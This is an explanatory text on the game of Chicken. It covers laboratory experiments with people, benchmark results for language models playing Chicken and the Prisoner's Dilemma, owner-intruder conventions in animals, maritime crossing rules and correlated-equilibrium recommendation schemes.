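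Many real standoffs are between groups whose members also disagree among themselves. Bornstein, Budescu and Zamir (1996), in *Cooperation in Intergroup, N-Person and Two-Person Games of Chicken*, compared repeated games between two individuals, among four individuals, and between two teams of two. In the team game, each player played Chicken against their own teammate as well as the other team. The teams cooperated considerably less than the players in either of the other games.

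The teams did worse than four individuals who faced a coordination problem of the same size, so the number of people involved doesn't explain the result. Bornstein and colleagues attribute most of the difference to the incentives in the team game. Players in all three games could signal before each round whether they meant to cooperate, so the experiment is not a pure test of play without help, but the teams did worse even though they could signal too. An analyst who treats a government or a union as a single driver may therefore underestimate the danger.

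### Fifty rounds with the same partner

The most detailed evidence on fixed pairs comes from Friedman, Rabanal and colleagues (2022), in *On the empirical relevance of correlated equilibrium*. They used these payoffs:

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Row swerves | 500, 500 | 200, 600 |
| Row goes straight | 600, 200 | 100, 100 |

In the mixed equilibrium each player goes straight half the time, and a quarter of rounds end in a collision.

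In the Chicken sessions, 136 participants played online. Each played eight scored matches of 50 rounds, with the same partner throughout a match and a randomly chosen partner for the next one. They could not send messages. Each round lasted four to eight seconds.

In the low-information sessions, players saw their own past choices and payoffs and a bar beside each of the two actions, but not the payoff table or their partner's choices. In half the sessions, the bars showed what each action had actually earned the player on average. In the other half, the bars compared what the player's current action had earned with what the other action would have earned in the same rounds. The high-information sessions had the same two kinds of bar, and players could also see their own payoff table and their partner's choices and payoffs.

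The results below cover the last 30 rounds of each match. Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.

| Information | What the bars showed | Both swerve | One swerves | Collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | What the other action would have earned | 7% | 85% | 7% |
| Low | What each action had earned | 39% | 49% | 12% |
| High | What the other action would have earned | 58% | 26% | 17% |
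| High | What each action had earned | 44% | 34% | 23% |
| Mixed equilibrium | | 25% | 50% | 25% |

In the first row, most pairs settled at or near a pure equilibrium, in which one partner kept winning and the other kept giving way. In the other three rows, many pairs learned to swerve together and earn 500 each, although swerving together is not an equilibrium of a single round.

### How regret leads to different outcomes

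The bars measure two kinds of regret. *Counterfactual regret* is how much more a player would have earned by choosing the other action in the same rounds, if the partner's actions had stayed the same. A player who swerved would have earned 100 more by going straight in each round when the partner also swerved, and 100 less in each round when the partner went straight. So the player regrets swerving if the partner swerved in more than half of the rounds in which the player did.

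Two players who always swerve will therefore both be tempted to go straight. But if one always goes straight and the other always swerves, neither would gain by switching alone. The player who goes straight gets 600 and would get 500 by swerving, while the player who swerves gets 200 and would get 100 by going straight. A pair that reaches this arrangement tends to stay there.

*Average regret* compares what each action has actually earned, on average, in the rounds when the player chose it. Suppose a player has gone straight ten times and swerved ten times, and the partner went straight in half of each set. Both actions have earned 350 on average. If both players then swerve for ten rounds, the player's average from swerving rises to 425. The average from going straight stays at 350, because the player hasn't tried it again. Swerving looks better, so the player keeps swerving. Counterfactual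 bars would have shown an average of 475 for going straight in those 20 rounds of swerving.

Friedman and colleagues simulated players who follow these rules, using three formulas for turning regret into a choice. With counterfactual regret, exactly one player swerved in 72% to 98% of rounds. With average regret, both swerved in 41% to 58%. The low-information results for real people were close to these, at 85% and 39% respectively. People were also more likely to switch the more regret they had, though they tended somewhat to keep making the same choice.

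The exception was the high-information treatment with counterfactual bars, where many players kept swerving together even though their screens showed that going straight would have earned them more. They could see what their partner did, and a player who took the extra 100 could expect the partner to go straight in later rounds. Regret is calculated as if the partner would have made the same choices anyway, so it leaves out this reaction.

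The experiment began as a test of a theorem by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell. If everyone switches in proportion to their counterfactual regret, the long-run frequencies of the outcomes approach a correlated equilibrium, a pattern that could also come from private recommendations that both players want to follow. A shared history might therefore replace an outside signal. The researchers were most interested in a fair and efficient equilibrium, in which the three outcomes other than a collision each happen a third of the time and both players average 433. The second row of the table comes closest to it, but pairs in that treatment varied widely. Pairs in the first row were more likely to have payoffs consistent with some correlated equilibrium (57%, against 36%), mostly because they had settled on one winner. Regret helped pairs avoid collisions but did not usually lead them to share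 the gains.

### Going straight as often without crashing as often

The table also shows that how often each side goes straight can be a misleading guide to how often they collide. In the first treatment, players in the two roles went straight 47% and 52% of the time, close to the 50% that the formula predicts. If they had chosen independently, they would have crashed in 24% of rounds. They crashed in only 7%, because one partner usually went straight when the other did not.

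With high information and average bars, players went straight less often, about 40% of the time, and crashed more. If they had chosen independently, they would have collided in 16% of rounds, but they collided in 23%. One likely reason is that the pairs differed so much. If some pairs swerve together nearly every time and others keep fighting, the second group has most of the collisions, and an estimate based on the overall rate of going straight is too low.

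Seeing more didn't reliably make people better off either. Players in both of these treatments averaged about 380 points a round. Many pairs in the second treatment found the outcome worth 500 points to each player, but collisions in other pairs cancelled out the gain.

### What language models do in Chicken

Researchers have also given the game to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. *GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest test. It used OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to write 1,535 short stories about high-stakes dilemmas, 379 of them with the structure of Chicken. In one of the Chicken stories, the security chiefs of two payment networks discover that someone has altered their shared ledger, and each must decide whether to report it or keep quiet. Each hopes the other will report it and take the blame, but if neither does, both networks may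 face disaster.

Two copies of the same model advised opposite sides without communicating. Each pair played a story once. The stories described the outcomes in words, without numbers. The table gives the share of stories in which the pair reached the outcome with the highest total payoff, for nine of the 15 models.

| Model | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 92% |
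| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 91% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18% | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% | 87% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 79% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49% | 66% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2% | 54% |
| Qwen3 30B | 13% | 44% |
| Qwen3 8B | 27% | 36% |

The 15 models averaged 77% on Chicken. This is not exactly the rate at which both sides swerved, because both swerving did not always give the highest total payoff. It did in 61% of the Chicken stories and tied with one side swerving in another 33%. In the remaining 6%, the total was highest when only one side swerved.

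DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash almost always failed to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma but almost always reached the highest combined payoff in Chicken. This makes sense because holding firm is always the better choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not in Chicken. A model's record in the Prisoner's Dilemma, which researchers have tested far more often, is therefore a poor guide to whether it will swerve in Chicken.

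Cooperation rates also vary widely between models from the same developer. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 50.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while at Google it rose from 8.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. Which of two models cooperates more can also depend on the test. Gemini 3 Flash was far more cooperative than GPT-5 Nano in these repeated games with abstract labels, but far less cooperative in the one-off stories used by Cobben and colleagues.

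Developers have since replaced all the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok models in the table. Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro became unavailable so quickly that Cobben and colleagues could not include them when they repeated part of the experiment. Cooperation changed so much between earlier versions that the current models may play Chicken differently.

### The same payoffs in different words

Older results show how much the story can matter. In *Same Game, Different Story*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues (2026) compared a game of Chicken presented as a business meeting between chief executives with the same game presented as a conversation between friends looking for a compromise. The payoffs were 10, 5, 3 and 2. They read the models' rates off charts in an earlier study by Nunzio Lorè and Babak Heydari, which had 300 runs for each combination of model and story.

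| Model | Swerves in the business story | Swerves in the friends story |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 99% |
| LLaMa-2 | 14% | 93% |
| GPT-3.5 | 13% | 34% |

In the mixed equilibrium for these payoffs, each player swerves 17% of the time. LLaMa-2 and GPT-3.5 swerve at close to that rate in the business story, but they aren't playing the equilibrium, because their rate changes in the friends story, where the payoffs are the same. All three models are long obsolete, so these results are useful mainly as a warning that tests using a single story can mislead.

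Newer models are also sensitive to presentation. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to their stories, the share of outcomes with the best total payoff, across the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken combined, fell by 10.6 percentage points on average. It fell by 15 to 30 points for the GPT-5 family and some others, and hardly changed for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-4o. Labels can have an even larger effect. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in four well-known games, the larger models cooperated nearly every time when the options were named "Cooperate" and "Defect", but all the models switched to a noisy mixture of choices when the names were "Circle" and "Square".

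### Models that swerve together and crash together

Repeated play can reveal habits that have little to do with Chicken. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) had each of four small open models play ten rounds against a copy of itself, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They set the game in six contexts and ran 100 pairs per model in each. In the mixed equilibrium, each player goes straight two-thirds of the time and the two collide in 44% of rounds. The models went straight 38% of the time and collided in 25% of rounds, and both swerved in 48%.

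The average hides the fact that in 97% of pairs of Qwen 2.5 7B, both copies changed their choice after every round. Most of these pairs changed in step, alternating between both swerving and both crashing. That earns each copy an average of 1.5 points a round, half of what it would get if both always swerved or if they took turns winning. Granite 3.3 8B did much the same. Both models also alternated in a game where swerving is always the better choice, so the habit is not a response to the dilemma. Lorè and colleagues suggest that the models may tend not to repeat their last answer, but did not test this.

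When the copies could exchange a one-sentence message before each round, collisions fell from 25% to 6%. But in Cobben and colleagues' Chicken stories, collisions rose from 6% to 26% when each copy read that the other side had promised to swerve, and to 38% when it read that a binding contract committed the other side to swerve.

The difference probably comes from who wrote the messages. In the first experiment, the copies wrote their own and could see over ten rounds how their partner behaved. In the second, the researchers told both copies the same thing and neither was bound by anything, so two copies that believed what they read would both go straight. This doesn't show that real contracts cause collisions, since a real contract would have stopped at least one copy from going straight.

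### Predicting a real standoff

The mixed equilibrium is a reasonable first estimate for strangers who meet once. If the two sides have met before, their history is a better guide. A pair in which the same side has always given way is much safer than the equilibrium predicts, and a pair that has fought repeatedly may be more dangerous. People who can observe each other's choices are more likely to learn to swerve together, but Friedman and colleagues also saw more collisions among them. A forecast for an AI model is sound only if it is based on testing the exact version in use with several descriptions of the same dispute.

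All of these estimates come from games with very low stakes. Participants in Friedman and colleagues' experiment earned about 19 Australian dollars, on top of a fixed fee, for 400 scored rounds, or less than five cents a round. Crashing instead of swerving cost them roughly one cent, and the language models lost nothing when they crashed. People may be far more careful when a crash means war or bankruptcy, but leaders who would be humiliated by yielding also have more to lose by swerving than a student in an experiment.

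A larger problem is that players in the laboratory could crash and keep playing. Pairs settled into a pure equilibrium, or into swerving together, by trying things and sometimes crashing, and the published averages leave out the first 20 rounds of each match, when players had the least experience. Two governments in their first nuclear crisis have no earlier rounds to learn from, and a collision might prevent them from ever playing again.

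## Letting roles and conventions decide who yields

Strangers have no earlier rounds to learn from, but they can still avoid a collision if they see some difference between them and both know what it means. Suppose the rule is that drivers heading north go straight and drivers heading south swerve. The direction of travel doesn't affect the payoffs, but the rule selects one of the two pure equilibria, so neither driver gains by breaking it. Nobody crashes, and a driver who heads north half the time averages a payoff of 6, the same as with a coin toss.

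Biologists call a difference like this an uncorrelated asymmetry, because it has nothing to do with what the prize is worth to either side or who would win a fight. The one they have studied most is which animal arrived first.

### The owner-intruder rule

Take the Hawk-Dove game with a prize of V = 50 and an injury cost of C = 100. The payoffs to the animal on the left are:

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
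|---|---|---|
| Hawk | −25 | 50 |
| Dove | 0 | 25 |

If the animals can't tell each other apart, in the mixed equilibrium a fraction V/C of them, here half, play Hawk. A quarter of meetings are fights. Hawks and Doves both average 12.5; for a Hawk, this is half of −25 plus half of 50.

Suppose that in every meeting one animal, the owner, reaches the place first, both animals know which one it was, and each animal is the owner in half its meetings. In *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (1976), Maynard Smith and Parker showed that the rule "fight if you are the owner, retreat if you are the intruder" is then stable. Biologists call it the Bourgeois strategy. The table shows what a single animal gets when all the others follow the rule.

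| What the animal does | As owner | As intruder | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the rule | 50 | 0 | 25 |
| Always plays Hawk | 50 | −25 | 12.5 |
| Always plays Dove | 25 | 0 | 12.5 |
| Fights as intruder, retreats as owner | 25 | −25 | 0 |

The lone Hawk loses by attacking owners who fight back, and the lone Dove by not pressing its claim as an owner against intruders who would have left.

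The animals' average of 25 equals what they would get if they were all Doves. The drivers' convention earns them an average of 6, less than the 7 each would get if both swerved.

Animals following the owner-intruder rule don't fight, but the prospect of a fight keeps intruders away. Parker and Rubenstein point out in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* that such a rule is stable only if a fight would do enough damage when neither animal yields.

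### Evolutionarily stable strategies

Butterflies don't work out equilibria, so biologists need a different reason to expect one. They assume that animals inherit their strategies and that payoffs measure offspring. An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is one that no rare alternative can displace once nearly everyone has adopted it. Write E(A, B) for the payoff to an animal playing A against one playing B. Then A is an ESS if, for every alternative B, one of these holds:

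- E(A, A) > E(B, A), or
- E(A, A) = E(B, A) and E(A, B) > E(B, B).

A rare mutant mostly meets the common type, so whether it spreads usually depends on how well it does in those meetings compared with the common type. If the two do equally well, the result depends on the few meetings in which the mutant faces another mutant.

The owner-intruder rule meets the first condition because it earns 25 against itself, more than any alternative earns against it. A population that plays Hawk half the time has to meet the second, because every strategy earns 12.5 against it. It does so, and is an ESS, if the animals cannot see who owns what. A mixing animal then averages −12.5 against a Hawk, where a second Hawk would get −25, and 37.5 against a Dove, where a second Dove would get 25. Once ownership is visible, the mixture fails the second condition. Two mutants who follow the owner-intruder rule average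 25 when they meet, while a mixing animal averages only 12.5 against either of them, so the rule spreads.

Changes in the share of Hawks over time show why roles matter so much. In a single population with 60% Hawks, Hawks get an average payoff of 5 and Doves get 10, so the share of Hawks falls. With 40% Hawks, Hawks average 20 and Doves 15, so the share rises. The population settles at half Hawks and half Doves.

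Suppose there are two populations, one red and one blue, whose members meet only the other colour. Each starts with half Hawks and half Doves, and then the share of Hawks among the reds drifts up to 55%. A blue Hawk now averages 8.75 and a blue Dove 11.25, so blue Hawks become rarer, which makes playing Hawk even more profitable for the reds. Eventually all the reds are Hawks and all the blues are Doves. In a single population, Hawks meet more Hawks as they become more common, but here red Hawks never meet each other. Owners and intruders are like the two colours because an owner meets only intruders, even though each animal is sometimes an owner and sometimes an intruder.

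### The reverse rule

If all owners retreat and all intruders fight instead, each animal still averages 25, and a lone Hawk or Dove still averages 12.5. Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) remark in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior* that a rule that the animal facing the sun retreats would work equally well. The basic theory predicts that some convention will settle the contest, but not which one.

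A stable rule can even favour the weaker animal. Suppose the larger animal always yields, although it would win a fight with probability x. If it breaks the rule and fights, its expected payoff is 50x − 100(1 − x), which is negative when x is below 2/3. Maynard Smith and Parker doubted that such rules exist in nature. The opposite rule, that the smaller animal yields, is also stable whenever this one is, and evolution is more likely to reach it.

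Rules that favour intruders seem to be very rare. Kokko and colleagues knew of only two examples. One is *Oecobius civitas*, a social spider in which owners leave when an intruder arrives, though they cite a later paper that casts doubt on this case. The other is a fish, the goldeye, observed in captivity. Maynard Smith's early explanation was that animals following this rule would evict each other too often to have time to breed.

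Kokko and colleagues tested that idea in a model in which the value of a territory depends on how everybody behaves. The reverse rule was still stable wherever full respect for owners was, and in some other conditions as well. The starting population made the difference. They started from a population in which everyone always fights and followed 1,000 randomly chosen combinations of death rates, fighting risks and chances of finding a territory. Intruders came to respect owners at least some of the time in 592 of them, the fighting continued in 398, and the reverse rule took over in only 10.

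This happens because when many intruders die in fights, the survivors find empty territories sooner, which makes waiting a better option for them. Owners then face fewer challengers, so a territory is worth more and they have more reason to defend it. The model shows how owners could come to win without being any stronger, but the 592 is not an estimate of how many species respect owners, since death rates in nature aren't spread evenly between 0 and 1.

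### The evidence from animals

The best-known test of the owner-intruder rule used the speckled wood butterfly. In an interview for Reflections on Papers Past, *Revisiting Davies 1978* (2018), the biologist Nick Davies recalls noticing males chasing rivals out of patches of sunlight in Wytham Woods. The males wait in these patches for females. As Leimar and McNamara (2023) describe in *Game theory in biology*, Davies caught an owner in a net, waited until another male had moved in, and then released the first. The new owner always won after a brief flight, and Davies subtitled his 1978 paper "the resident always wins". The loser had previously held the same spot, so strength could not easily explain the result.

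Later work did not support the claim that the resident speckled wood butterfly always wins. In Sweden, returning owners fought long battles and usually won, according to the University of Maryland lecture slide *Do ownership conventions really exist?* Wickman and Wiklund's *Territorial defence and its seasonal decline in the speckled wood butterfly* (1983) used film to show that males fight aggressively over sunspots, at first for 50 to 85 seconds on average. In an outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer. A controlled experiment by Darrell Kemp and Christer Wiklund suggested that the more aggressive males end up as owners. *Male speckled wood butterflies fighting*, an Oxford University Press page for an animal behaviour textbook, now describes the claim that residents always win as rejected.

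These flights may not even be fights. *Personality traits influence contest outcome, and vice versa, in a territorial butterfly* (2019) reports an experiment in which males that researchers had marked with a red dot were more likely to win than males marked with a green one. *Reexamining Sexual and Species Recognition in Butterflies* (2026) suggests that this is because males find a red-dotted rival less attractive and so give up chasing it sooner.

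Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners usually win because they fight better or value the place more. Holding a sunspot does help a male speckled wood butterfly mate. In *Mating success of resident versus non-resident males in a territorial butterfly*, Bergman, Gotthard and colleagues (2007) let females choose in a large enclosure, and the male holding the sunspot got about twice as many matings as his rival.

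A more convincing test would have the same two animals swap roles. Maynard Smith and Parker describe one that Hans Kummer did with hamadryas baboons, a species in which a male has lasting possession of one or more females. Kummer left a male with an unfamiliar female for 15 minutes while a second male watched. When he let the second male in, it avoided a fight. Later he repeated the experiment with a different female and the males' roles reversed, and the first arrival again kept her. A difference in strength can't explain both results, though each male may have valued the female slightly more after working to win her over.

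It is also hard to tell from field notes how often animals respect ownership, because when the convention works there is no fight to record. Kokko and colleagues mention a study of cichlid fish that left out the 95% of encounters in which the intruder simply retreated. Leaving out all such encounters hides respect for owners. But counting them all exaggerates it, because an intruder who leaves at once may only have been looking for an empty territory, as Grafen (1987) warns in *The logic of divisively asymmetric contests*.

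### Ships on crossing courses

People can agree on a convention in advance and write it down. When two ships are on crossing courses, each would rather the other turned, and both do worst if they collide. The international collision regulations, in force since 1977, assign the roles by position. NOAA's *International & U.S. Inland Navigation Rules*, the text published by the American ocean agency, sets them out as follows for two ships under engine power and in sight of each other:

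1. The ship that has the other on its own starboard (right-hand) side must give way. It should act early, make a substantial change, and avoid crossing in front of the other if it can.
2. The other ship, known as the stand-on vessel, must keep its course and speed.
3. The stand-on vessel may manoeuvre as soon as it becomes apparent that the other is not taking proper action.
4. The stand-on vessel must manoeuvre once the ships are so close that the other can no longer prevent a collision by itself.

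Holding course is a duty rather than a prize, because the ship that gives way has to plan its turn around the other's path. An unexpected turn by the stand-on vessel, even one meant as a courtesy, could bring back the risk of collision. For the same reason, a stand-on vessel that acts early should avoid turning left towards the other ship if it can, since the other ship may be about to turn right to pass behind it.

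The last two steps deal with a weakness of the simple table, which makes each side choose once and for all. If a collision is worth −100, a driver with priority should go straight only when the chance that the other fails to swerve is under 2%, and few captains could be that sure of a stranger. But the captain of a stand-on vessel can keep course while there is still room, watch what the other ship does, and turn if necessary. A careless captain on the give-way vessel might be tempted to leave the turning to the other ship, so the regulations add that the give-way vessel must still keep clear.

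The crossing rule's effect on collisions is hard to measure, but there is better evidence for a related convention, separate lanes for traffic in each direction. IMO's *COLREG*, an overview from the UN shipping agency, cites a 1981 study that counted 60 collisions in the Strait of Dover between 1956 and 1960 and 16 twenty years later, after lanes were introduced. Collisions rose sharply in places without lanes. Other things will have changed in those twenty years, and lanes work partly by keeping ships from meeting at all.

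### When a convention fails

A convention can settle who yields only if both sides see the same cue, read it the same way, and expect each other to comply. The cue must be clear, but it doesn't have to reflect strength. Suppose each animal in the example with V = 50 and C = 100 has a 10% chance of mistaking its role. In 9% of encounters, the owner knows its role but the intruder thinks it is the owner, so they fight. The average payoff falls from 25 to 20.5, which is still much better than the 12.5 they would average without a convention.

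Disputed ownership is worse than an occasional mistake because both sides have good grounds for their claims. Maynard Smith and Parker report an experiment by the biologist Gilbert on swallowtail butterflies in California, whose males occupy hilltops. A newcomer normally leaves when the occupant challenges it. Gilbert let two males use the same hilltop on alternate days and kept each in darkness while the other was using it. After two weeks he released both on the same day, and they had a long, damaging fight.

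The collision regulations reduce this danger by specifying what captains must assume when they are unsure. A captain who doubts whether his ship is overtaking another must assume that it is, and so keep clear. If both captains misjudge the situation, they are therefore more likely to both give way than to both hold on. When fog prevents the ships from seeing each other, the crossing rule does not apply and neither ship has priority. A captain who hears a fog signal ahead must generally slow to the minimum speed at which he can still steer.

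Two clear cues can also conflict. One government may claim a fishing ground because its boats got there first, and another because the ground is closer to its coast. Each has reason to insist on the cue that favours it, so the argument over which cue counts can itself become a game of Chicken. Ships avoid this because the regulations rank the cues. A motor ship normally gives way to a sailing ship, but a sailing ship that is overtaking must keep clear of the other vessel until it is well past, even if its position changes so that it seems to be crossing. Captains accepted this ranking before they knew who would have to yield in any particular meeting.

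A rule can also break down because the same side always loses. Grafen points out that the cost of injury, C, depends on the loser's future prospects. If animals need a territory to breed, owners keep theirs for a long time, and empty ones are rare, then an intruder who always retreats will probably never breed and has almost nothing to lose by fighting. With C at 0 and V still 50, attacking an owner is worth 25 and retreating is worth 0, so the intruder attacks. Grafen calls this the desperado effect. Speckled wood butterflies may avoid it, since sunlit patches come and go and a male without one now may find one within hours.

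A side can lose every time without revolting. In the standard table, a driver who always yields still gets 3 instead of 0, and many of the pairs in Friedman and colleagues' experiment settled into that pattern. Revolt becomes a danger when yielding leaves a side so badly off that a collision would be hardly any worse. Grafen's examples suggest that a rule can avoid this danger if those who yield now can expect to benefit later. A rule that favours older animals can last because young animals that stay out of fights can benefit from it when they are older, whereas a rule that favours the young cannot last because it offers old animals no such prospect. The crossing rule at sea is safer still in this respect, since a ship that gives way to one vessel may have priority over the next.

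## Using a shared signal or taking turns

If the two sides can't tell from any difference between them who should yield, they can let chance decide. Suppose the drivers toss a coin where both can see it. On heads Row goes straight and Column swerves, and on tails they do the reverse. In the standard table each driver then gets 6 on average, compared with 5.4 in the mixed equilibrium, and nobody crashes.

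The loser of the coin toss does best by accepting the result, even though nothing forces him to. If the coin lands heads and Row goes straight, Column gets 3 by swerving and 0 by going straight. Even if Column isn't sure Row will go straight, swerving is better for him as long as the chance is above 2/5. Row should go straight if he thinks the chance that Column will swerve is above 3/5.

The coin works only because each driver expects the other to follow it. If Row expects Column to ignore the toss, Row has no reason to follow it either, so ignoring the coin is also an equilibrium. As *Coordination via correlation* points out, an outside signal adds equilibria to a game that already had too many.

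### Telling each driver only his own move

The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1974 that a signal can give both drivers a higher average payoff than a coin toss. A mediator could, for example, draw one of three cards with equal probability. On the first card only Row goes straight, on the second only Column does, and on the third both swerve. The mediator privately tells each driver only his own move. If both obey, each averages (9 + 3 + 7)/3, or 6⅓.

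A driver who hears "go straight" knows that the other heard "swerve", because no card sends both straight. He gets 9 by obeying and 7 by disobeying. A driver who hears "swerve" knows that the other is equally likely to have heard "swerve" or "go straight". He also does better by obeying, since he expects 5 from swerving (the average of 7 and 3) and 4.5 from going straight (the average of 9 and 0).

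This wouldn't work if the mediator read the card aloud. On the third card, each driver would know the other was about to swerve and would want to go straight to get 9 instead of 7. A public draw can therefore only choose among outcomes that are already equilibria, and a fair one is worth at most 6 to each driver. With private advice, a driver told to swerve risks a crash by going straight, because the other may have been told to go straight.

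Aumann's scheme and the coin toss are both *correlated equilibria*, rules for randomly drawing private recommendations that each player wants to follow if the other does.

### How often both drivers can hear "swerve"

Let r be the probability of a card that sends only Row straight, c of one that sends only Column straight, y of one on which both yield, and x of one that sends both into a crash. Duffy and Feltovich derive four conditions for the standard table:

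- Row obeys "go straight" if 9r ≥ 7r + 3x, which simplifies to 2r ≥ 3x.
- Row obeys "swerve" if 7y + 3c ≥ 9y, which simplifies to 3c ≥ 2y.
- Column obeys "go straight" if 2c ≥ 3x.
- Column obeys "swerve" if 3r ≥ 2y.

The best scheme that treats the drivers equally has x = 0, because crashes only lower the payoffs, and r = c. Then y = 1 − 2r, and the conditions for "swerve" become 3r ≥ 2(1 − 2r), so r must be at least 2/7. The mediator can therefore tell both drivers to swerve at most 3/7 of the time, and each driver wins 2/7 of the time. Each driver's average payoff is 7 × 3/7 + 12 × 2/7, or 6 3/7.

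At this limit, a driver who hears "swerve" thinks there is a 2/5 chance that the other heard "go straight". At that probability, swerving and going straight are equally good for him, just as in the mixed equilibrium. If the mediator told both to swerve any more often, he would disobey. For example, if the mediator always told both to swerve, he would know that the other driver had also been told to swerve, so he would go straight.

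In *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas*, Puelma Touzel (2026) works out this limit for the whole family of Chicken games, with traffic-light colours as the recommendations. In the letters used here, the largest possible y is

(S − P) / ((S − P) + 2(T − R)).

A stronger temptation to go straight lowers the limit, and a worse collision raises it. With a collision worth −100, the mediator could tell both drivers to swerve 96% of the time. But this helps the drivers only if 2R is greater than T + S. Otherwise they get no more in total when both swerve than when one wins, so a coin toss is already the best fair scheme.

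Correlated equilibria can also be worse than no advice. Suppose the mediator sends both drivers straight a quarter of the time and lets each win 3/8 of the time. All four conditions hold, so each driver is willing to obey if the other does, but each averages only 4.5.

### Whether people obey

Duffy and Feltovich tested four schemes on 192 people, who played the standard table for 20 rounds with recommendations and 20 without. Everyone knew the probabilities, and the instructions said the recommendations were optional.

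| Scheme | What it recommended | Payoff if all obey | Advice followed | Match if ignored | Collisions | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | | 15.9% | 5.39 |
| "Nash" | One winner, as in a coin toss | 6 | 67% | 50% | 11.3% | 5.65 |
| "Good" | Aumann's three cards | 6.33 | 73% | 53% | 14.0% | 5.44 |
| "Bad" | One winner 80%, collision 20% | 4.8 | 54% | 48% | 19.2% | 5.18 |
| "Very good" | Both swerve 80%, one winner 20% | 6.8 | 60% | 58% | 16.9% | 5.35 |

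The column "Match if ignored" shows how often people's choices would have matched the advice by chance if they had ignored it and played the mixed equilibrium. By that standard, only the first two schemes had much influence.

The "very good" scheme is not a correlated equilibrium. A player who hears "swerve" knows there is an 8/9 chance that the other player heard the same, so his expected payoff is 8 from going straight and about 6.6 from obeying. People followed about 75% of the recommendations to swerve at first, and just over half by the end. If their only aim had been to please the experimenters or to reach the highest total, they would have kept obeying.

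The "bad" scheme is a correlated equilibrium, but people mostly ignored it too. So a scheme probably has to leave people better off as well as give each of them a reason to obey. The experiment can't exclude a referee's alternative explanation, that the two successful schemes involved easier probabilities. In those schemes, the chance that the other player heard a given recommendation was always zero, a half or one, while the other two schemes required people to reason with thirds or ninths.

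The payoffs are less encouraging, because the differences between the four schemes were small enough to be due to chance. Aumann's cards should in theory earn a third of a point more than the coin toss, but they earned slightly less. The loser of a coin toss should swerve if the winner obeys at least 40% of the time. With Aumann's cards, a player told to swerve should do so only if they think a player told to go straight will obey at least 80% of the time, assuming that everyone told to swerve does. Two sides that don't trust each other would therefore be wise to toss a coin, since it works with less obedience.

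People may not even need to know how often each recommendation comes up. In *Learning Correlated Equilibria*, Arifovic, Boitnott and Duffy simulated players who began with random strategies and without this information. The simulated players tended to keep whichever strategies would have earned the most in the previous two rounds, and they learned to use the recommendations in much the same way as Duffy and Feltovich's participants.

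### Why people disobey

In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, players obeyed only 57% of recommendations to go straight, compared with 78% of recommendations to swerve, even though being told to go straight favored them. A player who swerves when told to go straight gives up 2 points if the other player swerves as told, but avoids a crash if the other disobeys and goes straight.

The same thing happened in a newer experiment, *Following Recommendations from Public and Private Correlation Devices* (Bone, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2024). It used payoffs of 17, 14, 11 and 2, so a coin toss and Aumann's three cards were both worth an average of exactly 14 to each player.

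| Scheme | Obeyed "go straight" | Obeyed "swerve" | Obeyed overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 69% | 88% | 78% |
| Three cards | 65% | 75% | 72% |

The overall difference between the schemes could be due to chance, but the difference in obedience to "swerve" probably isn't. After a coin toss, a loser who goes straight against an obedient winner gets 2 instead of 11. With the three cards, disobeying "swerve" lowers a player's payoff by only 3 on average, because the other player may have been told to swerve too. The 75% obedience to "swerve" with the cards is no improvement over play without advice, since players in the mixed equilibrium also swerve 75% of the time. The cards affected play through the recommendation to go straight, which those players would have matched only 25% of the time.

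Cason and Sharma (2006), in *Recommended Play and Correlated Equilibria*, studied why players disobey a mediator. Their mediator told only one side to yield 75% of the time and both sides to yield 25% of the time. People playing against other people obeyed roughly 80% of the recommendations, and they obeyed more often against robots that always did as the mediator said. To check whether this was because people didn't mind what a robot earned, Cason and Sharma ran a version in which another person received the robot's earnings, and people still followed the advice. They concluded that people disobeyed mainly because they were unsure what the other player would do, rather than because of how they felt about the other player's earnings.

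Cason and Sharma also concluded that players often reject recommendations. Duffy and Feltovich find this somewhat pessimistic because players followed about 80% of them. They say the version of the study published in 2007 found that doubt about the other player, concern about the other's payoff and mistakes all had some effect. They expect the same of their own participants.

Fairness matters when the split is lopsided enough. Anbarcı, Feltovich and Gürdal (2018), in *Payoff inequity reduces the effectiveness of correlated–equilibrium recommendations*, used six versions of the Battle of the Sexes, in which both players got nothing if they failed to coordinate. When the favoured player stood to get 10 and the other 7, people followed 84% of the recommendations that put them at a disadvantage. When the unfavoured player stood to get only 1, they followed 58% if the favoured player would get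 7, 47% if 10, and 41% if 13. The unfavoured player's payoff was the same in all three cases, so some people were willing to give up a small sum to stop someone else from getting a large one. Even so, when one player could decide whether the pair would receive recommendations, that player asked for them 78% of the time.

### Designing a scheme that others will obey

In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) asked people to design a signal, rather than follow one, by choosing its probabilities. The players were robots that followed the signal only if it was in their interest, and the designers earned more when the worse-off robot did better. Designers had five attempts at each game.

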